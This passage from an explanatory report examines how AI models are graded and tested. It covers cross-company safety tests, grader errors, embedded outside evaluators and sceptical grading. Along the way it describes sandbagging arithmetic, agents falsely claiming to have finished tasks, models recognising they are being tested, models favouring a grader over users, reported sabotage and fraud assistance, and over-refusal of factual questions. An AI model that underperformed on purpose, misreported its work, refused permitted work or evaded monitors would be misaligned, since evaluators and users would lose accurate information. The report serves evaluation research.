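If the advantage were reliably positive, evaluators would have good reason to ask models about themselves before and during a test. They could look more closely at tasks where a model's stated confidence was unusually high or low. If a model's answers indicated that another tool or more time would help, they could provide it and measure the difference.

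Evaluators still couldn't use a model's forecast as its score, because a model can predict which tasks it will fail better than any outsider can and still overestimate how many it will solve. Self-knowledge also wouldn't help a model grade another company's system, and it would be useful only if the model reported it. GPT-6 Astra's write-up didn't explain where its training technique came from, although the model was in a better position than anyone to do so.

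Better self-knowledge would also make it easier for a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To hit a particular score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer. Suppose it can solve 50% of a test but predicts it can solve 80%, and it is aiming for a score of 40%. It would deliberately fail half of the tasks it predicted it could solve and score about 25%, whereas a model with an accurate view of its abilities could score exactly 40%. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

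## Assessments that cross company lines in practice

A model's account of its own work is often too favourable, so a developer may ask another organisation to test the model. Competitors, nonprofits and government institutes have run such tests since 2025. An outside tester brings different tests and has less reason to want a good result. But it usually knows the model less well than the developer does, and it may still use a language model to grade the results.

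### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published their results on the same day in August. The exchange is useful because OpenAI described in detail how its grading went wrong, although the tests measured safety rather than ability and newer models have since replaced all six.

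OpenAI (2025) tested whether the models put a developer's instructions before a user's, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), made up facts, or schemed, for example by lying about what they had done. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse. Both companies automated some of the work. OpenAI used automatic graders for jailbreaks and factual questions, and Anthropic used language models to hold simulated conversations and score the transcripts.

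OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions when they couldn't search the web. On one of the two factual tests, o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers as the Claude models, so the models differed mainly in how often they answered. Suppose two models are right on half of the questions they attempt. If one attempts 30 questions out of 100 and the other attempts all 100, the first gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers, while the second gives 50 of each. The first looks safer, but the second looks more useful. OpenAI counted the refusals as a fault, but a developer that had trained its model to be cautious might not have.

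Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than expected to help with clearly harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that some of OpenAI's models gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, so the exchange may have confirmed known problems more than it found new ones. OpenAI still valued the less familiar tests, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

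### What OpenAI's grader got wrong

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each one in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or asking how people did such things in the past. An automatic grader then scored how harmful each answer was. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures, they concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the grader.

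One prompt was a request for ways a landlord could keep out families with babies, old people and disabled people without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader counted this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, and cited the Fair Housing Act, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the two Claude models. OpenAI says the grader tended to misread answers that declined or redirected a request in a nuanced way.

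The scoring rule amplified these errors. OpenAI's score covers only the 10% of attempts that did the most harm, or about 120 of the 1,200. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 safely, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of the answers as fully harmful. All 12 fall among the worst 120, so the model scores 90% instead of 100%. With an error rate of 2%, it scores 80%. If the grader's error rate were one percentage point higher for one model than for another, the first would therefore appear ten points less safe.

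The grader also gave an odd verdict on one of the factual questions, where an answer key should make grading easier. Asked for the title of the second video uploaded to YouTube, Opus 4 replied that it was "difficult to identify", and the grader marked this as correct. OpenAI suggests that the grading rewards careful answers, but a grading mistake seems at least as likely, since every question in that test has exactly one right answer.

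The jailbreak errors can be explained without family preference, even though OpenAI's grader was harsher on Anthropic's models. A grader that recognises only blunt refusals will mark down whichever company's model refuses more tactfully. A reader who had only the scores would have missed these errors and concluded that Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3.

### Tests built around the tester's own models

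OpenAI also warned that some of the comparisons were unfair because it had developed the tests on its own models. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found to work against particular OpenAI models. If two models each failed on 10% of all possible prompts, but their failures were unrelated, and testers kept only the prompts that defeated the first model, the first would fail all of them and the second only 10%. Claude did very well on this test, which OpenAI said was to be expected.

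The scheming tests had the same weakness. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems, to build 13 simulated tasks, and ran each one 100 times. One task gave the agent an impossible programming job and checked whether it falsely claimed to have finished. Almost all the tasks came from probing OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which should have given Claude an advantage, so its results may be slightly flattering. Even so, the two companies' models performed almost the same. Models from both companies also sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

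Treating the models equally can cause problems too. In another test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. OpenAI's models can receive a separate developer message that helps to enforce such a rule, but Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out. With the message, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Omitting it made the comparison fairer but less informative about how OpenAI's models would behave in a real product.

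### What a rival can and cannot add

OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation". But a rival has a different bias, because it gains when a competitor looks bad. That bias isn't obvious in the results of the 2025 exchange. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, and Techzine reports that OpenAI's o3 was the most robust model tested. This is encouraging, but each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be fair.

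AI companies also control whether rivals can test their models. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use. The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange, and later tests have gone in only one direction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's research blog, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such a report can reveal real problems, but the companies whose models it covers don't get to run their own tests on Claude in return.

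### Independent organisations and independent judges

An outside organisation can be fully independent of a developer and still use that developer's model as a grader. The table gives examples from the benchmarks described earlier.

| Who runs the test | The judge comes from the graded model's developer | The judge comes from another company |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI's GDPval grader, based on GPT-5, grading OpenAI's models | Google DeepMind using GPT-6 Luna to grade Gemini |
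| An outside organisation | Artificial Analysis using GPT-5.6 Luna to grade OpenAI's models | Artificial Analysis using GPT-5.6 Luna to grade Claude |

Having an outside organisation run the test changes who gains from a high score, and changing the judge reduces the risk of a model favouring its own family. Neither step ensures that the judge is accurate. OpenAI's jailbreak test had both an outside tester and an outside grader, and Claude still lost marks for safe answers.

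The choice of grader matters even more if the developer has used the same grader in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions over the course of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. If an outside evaluator then used the same grader, the score would partly measure how well the model had learned to satisfy that grader's preferences.

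Many outside evaluators depend on automatic grading. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a set of specialised models to grade answers in its AILuminate safety benchmark, and warns that this adds noise to the results. The practice is common enough that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of official evaluators, published guidance on it in July 2026 (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

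### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model can learn little about how the company tested it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Earlier that year, several companies let the nonprofit METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

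In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the company provided the six with equipment and workspace. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

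Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one of the first results, a METR report on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

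METR based its main calculation on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines benchmark results. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If any of the benchmarks relied on a judge that became too generous as models improved, as the judge for the Remote Labor Index did, progress would look faster than it was.

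METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens for using AI models and spent most of them on data analysis. It was therefore probably relying on Claude to help it assess Anthropic. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and analysing data is different from grading a model's work. But an evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on its models, so it needs to disclose both its funding and its use of those models.

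### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI announced a similar programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works on a narrower subject than METR does at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's agreement.

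| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
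| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

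Transluce can likewise report how redactions affected its findings. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it received. Its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can read findings the public can't about internal-only models.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing it early could help attackers. There is less reason to delay an ordinary capability score, which may be out of date within months.

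Critics say the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this view among AI safety researchers, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

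Even with limited access, outside researchers can find problems that the company has missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Of the four new assessments, Transluce's is the most relevant to grading, because its staff will read OpenAI's internal tests and many past transcripts. They could check whether the verdicts match what the models did, as OpenAI's staff did with the jailbreak answers, but the pilot has only just begun.

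### A test that hid the prompts and the model

Outside testers who send their questions to a company's servers also risk the company recording the questions and using them in training. If a model's true success rate is 50%, but it has already seen a fifth of the questions and now gets all of those right, its score rises to 60%. The company could instead give the testers its weights, the numbers that make up the model, but it will rarely want to.

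In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried to avoid both risks with an evaluation in which it could not read the test prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the model and the prompts ran together in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined's software managed the approval and running of each side's code. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried the method in 2024, but with a public model and public questions, so neither had confidential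 material to protect.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because the enclave ran on Google's cloud service. The hardware produces cryptographic evidence of which software is running, a process called attestation, which makes it much harder to change the software unnoticed. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the project's technical report discusses what the pilot couldn't verify and where it still depended on trusting Google.

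"Double-blind" is a questionable name for this. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug. Here the evaluators knew they were testing Gemini, and the blinding applied to each side's confidential material. This matters for grading because a judge may change its score when told whose work it is marking, as the experiments with false authorship labels showed, and hiding the prompts from Google does not prevent that.

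A drawback of the secrecy is that Google could not check for grading mistakes because, according to OpenMined, it could not see the model's responses either. OpenAI had found its grader's errors in 2025 by reading the answers, which only the evaluator can do in a blind test.

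## Sceptical grading: the case for it and against it

Many of the errors described so far made models look more capable than they were. An evaluator might respond with sceptical grading, which means deliberately leaning towards lower estimates of what a model can do. This lowers inflated scores, but it also lowers accurate ones, and a correction that suits a weak model can be badly wrong for a strong one.

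### Three ways to lean low

The simplest way to make a judge sceptical is to tell it to be strict. The tone of the instruction matters less than how it tells the judge to handle doubtful cases. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training models, includes a prompt that begins "You are a skeptical but fair math verifier". The prompt nevertheless favours the work being graded, because it tells the judge to accept a solution whenever a suspected mistake is ambiguous.

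Strictness can also come from the scoring rule. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical". The paper calls this rule "strict on purpose".

Another way is to leave the judge alone and discount its score, for example by halving it or subtracting ten points.

An evaluator can also start from a low prior, an estimate made before seeing the results, and raise it in response to the evidence. For example, the prior might be that a new model will do about as well as the last one. If the new model scores much higher, the evaluator reports a figure between the prior and the score.

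### Reasons to lean low

The best reason for sceptical grading is that many judges are too generous. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed more than twice as much of two new models' work as people did. *OSReward* (2026) found similar leniency when it tested how well judges could tell whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Most of the judges accepted nearly all the successes but also many of the failures. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes. Accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common mistake and accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

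*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, reaches a similar conclusion about judges in general. In one study it cites, a language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

Developers' incentives are another reason for caution. A company that announces a new model is also advertising it, and can choose which results to publish. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, argues that incentives systematically distort what AI companies say about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The distortion may be fairly small, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that anything leaders predicted within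 six months would take six to 18 months.

In some uses, overestimating a model does more harm than underestimating it. A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with an agent that can't keep books may lose far more than a firm that waits another year. False passes are especially harmful when a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train a model, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could be enough to get a false pass. These tricks raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

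Strictness is also useful when a model can revise its work in response to the judge's criticism. Anthropic found that judges tend to be generous towards work by language models, and that making a separate judge sceptical was much easier than making a model critical of its own work. If the judge wrongly rejects a good draft, the result is usually one more round of revision, whereas a wrong rejection in a benchmark is counted in the score.

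### What strict instructions do to a judge

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer for reference. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false passes. With a long prompt of detailed rules and examples, the figure was 52.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, and averaged 96.5% across all the versions tested.

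At that accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the short prompt, about 17 of them would be false passes and 4 would be wrong rejections. With the long prompt, there would be 11 false passes and 10 wrong rejections. The longer prompt therefore mostly replaced false passes with wrong rejections.

The long prompt did more than tell judges to be strict, so the experiment doesn't isolate that instruction. The verdicts treated as correct also came partly from the judges' own majority view. Still, the results suggest that one instruction won't suit every judge. On 124 answers where the judges almost always agreed, all of GPT-5.5's errors were wrong rejections and all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's were false passes. Greater strictness might help Gemini, but it would push GPT-5.5 further towards wrong rejections.

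*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) varied strictness more directly, by having four judges grade the same safety cases with a strict rubric and then a lenient one. Depending on the judge, 32% to 70% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Judges clearly follow instructions about strictness. But they also changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the cases that were supposed to be clear-cut, so the strictness of the rubric decided a large part of the result.

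*When Verification Fails* (2026) provides evidence of what a judge gains and loses, from tests on solutions to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition maths problems (AIME). In one version, the judge treated anything not shown to be true as false (a closed-world assumption). The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Questions | Version | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
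|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Ordinary | 62.3% | 41.9% |
| GPQA | Closed-world | 56.5% | 31.8% |
| AIME | Ordinary | 77.8% | 32.4% |
| AIME | Closed-world | 70.4% | 24.3% |

Both rates fell on both sets of questions. The gap between them, which measures how well the judge tells good work from bad, grew from about 20 to 25 points on the science questions and from 45 to 46 on the maths problems. These are small changes for a test with only 69 correct science solutions and 27 correct maths solutions. On the science questions, the stricter judge rejected 13 more incorrect solutions but identified the mistake in only five more, so many of the extra rejections were right by luck.

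### OptimismBench

A sceptical instruction makes most sense if models are optimistic by default. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested this for predictions about everyday life, business and health. The two researchers, from the company Holistic AI and University College London, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two numbers should add up to 100%, so any excess or shortfall reveals a lean:

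skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

If a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, the skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic. The paper's abstract gives these numbers as an example of a distortion. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average skew, and GLM-4.7-flash had the highest, at 16.6 points. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

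The researchers then warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as about a third of its 10-point skew. The comparison is rough because the skew combines two estimates, while the 3.6 points is the change in a single average. The researchers also tested the warning on only one model.

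OptimismBench is weak evidence about grading. Its scenarios have no known outcomes, so a positive skew shows that a model's answers are inconsistent but not that its predictions are too high. The direction of the skew also depended on the question. In a small trial, all seven models leaned optimistic when rating the importance of opportunities and risks, but six leaned cautious when recommending what to do. A model that is optimistic about start-ups could therefore still grade spreadsheets harshly.

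Sceptical prompts have helped a little in a related task, where agents answered questions using tools that sometimes returned corrupted information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that the prompts improved the agents' answers by 1.4 to 5.7 points, though the agents weren't grading anyone's work.

### Why a stricter judge isn't a better judge

Suppose a judge forms an impression of how good each piece of work is and passes everything above a threshold. Telling it to be strict raises the threshold, so it rejects more bad work but also more good work. Its impressions are no more accurate. To separate good work from bad more reliably, the judge needs better information or more skill.

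A pass mark works the same way. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of website building, raising the share of criteria required for a pass from 75% to 90% lowered the average score from 58.2% to 44.9%. When Min and colleagues lowered the pass mark for recorded agent sessions from 4 to 3 out of 5, the pass rate for one type of behaviour rose from 8.1% to 26.8%. The ranking of the behaviours that mattered for their conclusions stayed the same.

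Suppose a lenient judge accepts 90% of good work and 12% of bad work, while a strict judge accepts 60% and 4%. The pass-rate equation then gives the following benchmark scores for a weak model and a strong one.

| True rate | Score from the lenient judge | Score from the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 18% | 9% |
| 40% | 43% | 26% |

The strict judge gets the weak model's score almost exactly right, but only because its mistakes cancel out. In 1,000 attempts, it wrongly rejects 33 good pieces of work and wrongly accepts 37 bad ones. Its mistakes don't cancel out on the strong model's work, so it scores that model 14 points too low.

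These rates are invented, but judges like the strict one exist. *Checking the Checkers* reports that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect maths answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. How much more good work a stricter judge rejects depends on how much its ratings of good and bad work overlap. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width, the lenient judge could cut its false-pass rate to 4% and still accept about 76% of good work. The strong model would then score 33%, still well below 40%.

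A strict judge can be the better choice for selecting individual pieces of work to use, even when it is worse for measuring ability. For the weak model, 57% of the work that the strict judge passes is good, compared with 40% for the lenient judge.

Some forms of strictness may help a judge tell good work from bad by making it look for something it would otherwise miss. *OSReward* suggests telling the judge to verify that the task is complete, but doesn't test this. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) has a model check a proof several times and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. When GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected proofs that human annotators had marked as correct, most of the rejections were for serious errors that the annotators had missed. Smaller models rejected many sound proofs, so the extra checks are worthwhile only with a capable judge.

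### Why a flat discount fails

Discounting the lenient judge's scores has much the same problem as using a strict judge. Halving them gives 9% for the weak model, which is about right, and 22% for the strong one, which is even further below the correct figure than the strict judge's 26%. Subtracting ten points instead gives 8% and 33%. No fixed reduction works for both models, because the weak model's score is about ten points too high and the strong model's is only three points too high.

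Some judges aren't generous to begin with. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tested whether agents could recover from errors while using a computer, human graders and GPT-5.6 Terra each passed 29 of 245 cases. Only 22 of these were the same, so the judge wrongly passed seven cases and wrongly rejected seven. These errors cancelled out in the judge's total, so halving it would have been a mistake. In *Omni2Web* (2026), a test of building websites from audio and video, the judge gave scores about ten points lower than people did on several measures and about the same on others. The judge in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) was also slightly harsher than experts who graded the same runs without seeing its verdicts.

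An evaluator therefore has to compare a judge's grades with human grades before deciding which way to correct them, and that comparison gives a better correction than a rule of thumb would.

### Where a low prior belongs

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, which makes a low prior seem more careful than a discount. But if the prior applies to the model's score, biased evidence can overcome it just as easily.

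Suppose an evaluator expects a new model to complete 4% of projects and gives this expectation as much weight as 48 graded projects. The judge then passes 45 of 240 projects, or 18.8%. The usual way to combine the two is:

estimate = (48 × 4% + 45) ÷ (48 + 240) = 16.3%

These are roughly the Remote Labor Index figures for Claude Opus 4.8, for which people accepted 8.3% of projects. The prior removes only about a quarter of the error, and it removes less in a larger test. If the judge passed 450 of 2,400 projects, the estimate would be 18.5%, because the formula treats each verdict as accurate and the prior counts for less as the number of verdicts grows.

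The evaluator could give the prior more weight, but the prior would need to count as much as about 580 projects to bring the estimate down to 8.3%. Even accurate grades could then hardly raise the estimate. If people accepted 40% of a later model's work on the same 240 projects, the evaluator would still report less than 15%.

The evaluator doubts the judge, so the prior should describe how often the judge passes bad work. The table shows the true share of good work implied by each of two scores at different false-pass rates, assuming the judge accepts 90% of good work.

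| Assumed false-pass rate | True rate if the judge reports 18.8% | True rate if the judge reports 43.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 48% |
| 5% | 16% | 45% |
| 10% | 11% | 42% |
| 12% | 9% | 40% |
| 15% | 5% | 38% |

An evaluator who thinks the false-pass rate is between 5% and 15% should conclude that the first model's true rate is between 5% and 16%, and the second's between 38% and 45%. Allowing for false passes reduces the low score by a much larger proportion than the high one, which a strict judge or a flat discount doesn't do. The uncertainty about the judge stays in these ranges however many projects are graded, so the evaluator won't mistake a large test for an accurate one.

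The prior still has to be realistic. The Remote Labor Index judge's record on older models, for example, was a poor guide to its false-pass rate on newer ones. Gold labels on a new model's work would give a better estimate of that rate.

### When the cautious estimate is the high one

Leaning towards low scores is cautious only if overestimating a model is worse than underestimating it. For dangerous abilities, underestimating is usually worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that several AI companies have specified abilities that would make a model too risky without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The companies use test results to decide whether a model needs those safeguards, so a score that is too low could lead them to release a dangerous model without them.

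Suppose a rule requires safeguards for any model that completes at least 25% of the steps in a simulated attack, and a new model actually completes 35%. The strict judge described above would give it 24%, so it would not get safeguards. The lenient judge would give it 39%, which is also wrong but correctly leads to safeguards.

Sceptical grading could also reinforce a developer's bias in such tests. A company benefits from a high score when it wants to sell a model, but from a low one when a high score would force it to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Anyone who discounts results because of the company's incentives has to ask which result the company would prefer.

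Decision theory gives a simple rule for unequal costs. Someone deciding whether to act should do so if the probability that action is needed is higher than:

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be nine times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the company should add safeguards once the probability of danger is above 10%. A business deciding whether to let an agent handle its accounts may have more to lose from overestimating the agent than from underestimating it. If using an agent that fails would be three times as bad as missing out on one that works, the business should wait until it is more than 75% sure that the agent can do the job.

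Businesses and a safety team can use the same honest probability. If an evaluator lowers it because overestimates are bad for businesses, the safety team gets a number that is wrong for its purpose and may not be able to undo the change.

### What the forecasting record shows

Evaluators who start from a low prior are in effect forecasting slow progress, and such forecasts have done badly. Todd found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, yet the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

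Some forecasts about AI were wrong by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Lenient grading can't explain these misses. A program can check FrontierMath answers, and the forecasts were also too low for outcomes that nobody grades, such as revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

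The forecasting record is worse in some areas than in others. Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was close to the actual score on most benchmarks. The median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, compared with an actual score of 40.7%, and 60% for the computer tasks in OSWorld, compared with 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

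The forecasting record doesn't show that today's grades are too low, because a grade judges work that already exists rather than predicting the future. But the record is evidence against assuming that a new model is probably like the last one. The prior described above would have reduced Claude Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to 13.9%, even though humans, not an automated judge, had graded the work.

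### When the model is right and the marker is wrong

A sceptical evaluator may treat a disagreement with the answer key as the model's mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be unfair to a strong model. The team collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and compared the numerical answers of five AI agents with the physicists' own. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers didn't match. When the team consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions each time. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

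The team did not use a language model to grade these answers because it would have added another source of error. The problem was in the gold labels, so a stricter comparison with those labels would not have revealed it.

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of strong models the most. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that solves every problem scores at most 90%, unless it happens to make the same mistakes. A model that solves 40% of the problems loses only about four points, because it would have failed most of the affected questions anyway. As models approach the level of the experts who write the tests, a larger share of their apparent failures will be mistakes by the experts.

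Automatic checkers can be unfair in a similar way. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that GPT-6 Astra had written to check the work of AI agents. Some rejected valid solutions because they imposed rules that weren't part of the task, such as requiring one format when the instructions allowed several. The study selected checkers that had failed, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### An unbiased estimate with a separate margin

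The alternative to sceptical grading is to estimate the model's ability as accurately as possible and report that estimate with a range. The evaluator then adds an explicit safety margin, sized for the particular decision.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives one way of doing this without changing the judge. It estimates the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates from a small set of gold labels, then moves the cut-off for the decision. The paper applies the method to limits on a model's failure rate, but the same formula works for a required success rate:

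adjusted cut-off = false-pass rate + (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) × required true rate

If a buyer needs a model to succeed 20% of the time, the cut-off score is about 28% with the lenient judge and 15% with the strict one. Both cut-offs correspond to the same true ability, so making the judge strict doesn't help here. It can also make the result less precise. In a test of 240 projects where the judges' error rates are known, the corrected score for the model with a true success rate of 40% would have a standard error of 4.1 points with the lenient judge and 5.1 with the strict one.

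Keeping the margin separate lets people with different needs use the same result. For the model the judge scored at 18.8%, a plausible range was 5% to 16%. A firm thinking of replacing staff could plan on 5%, while a team looking for dangerous abilities should plan on 16%. If a later study finds that the judge's false-pass rate was 12%, both can replace the range with a figure near 9%.

One practical argument for sceptical grading is that people tend to repeat a headline score and forget the range, so a low number may protect careless readers better than an honest estimate with a caveat. That is a good reason to put the range in the headline, but a single low number would still mislead anyone using the test to look for danger.

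The more serious objection is that an unbiased estimate needs gold labels, which many evaluators don't have. Without them, an evaluator can't know how far a judge's score is from the truth, and a sceptical reader is right to doubt a commercial claim that depends on that score. The evaluator can still publish the uncorrected score with a table like the one above, showing the true rate implied by each plausible false-pass rate. A buyer and a safety team can then each see how much their decision depends on the judge.

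## What it takes to validate a model-graded result

An unbiased estimate of a model's ability requires gold labels from experts. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about the model's level of ability or its rank among other models, then draws a fresh sample of the newest model's outputs and has experts grade it blind. Comparing the experts' verdicts with the judge's gives the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates, which are needed to correct the score and report its uncertainty. Sometimes the comparison shows that the judge adds nothing, because the experts' grades alone give a more precise estimate.

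### Deciding what to claim

A claim about a level, such as "this model completes 8% of freelance projects", depends on both of the judge's rates. A claim about a ranking can need less. If the judge has the same rates for two models, subtracting one model's pass-rate equation from the other's removes the false-pass rate on its own and leaves:

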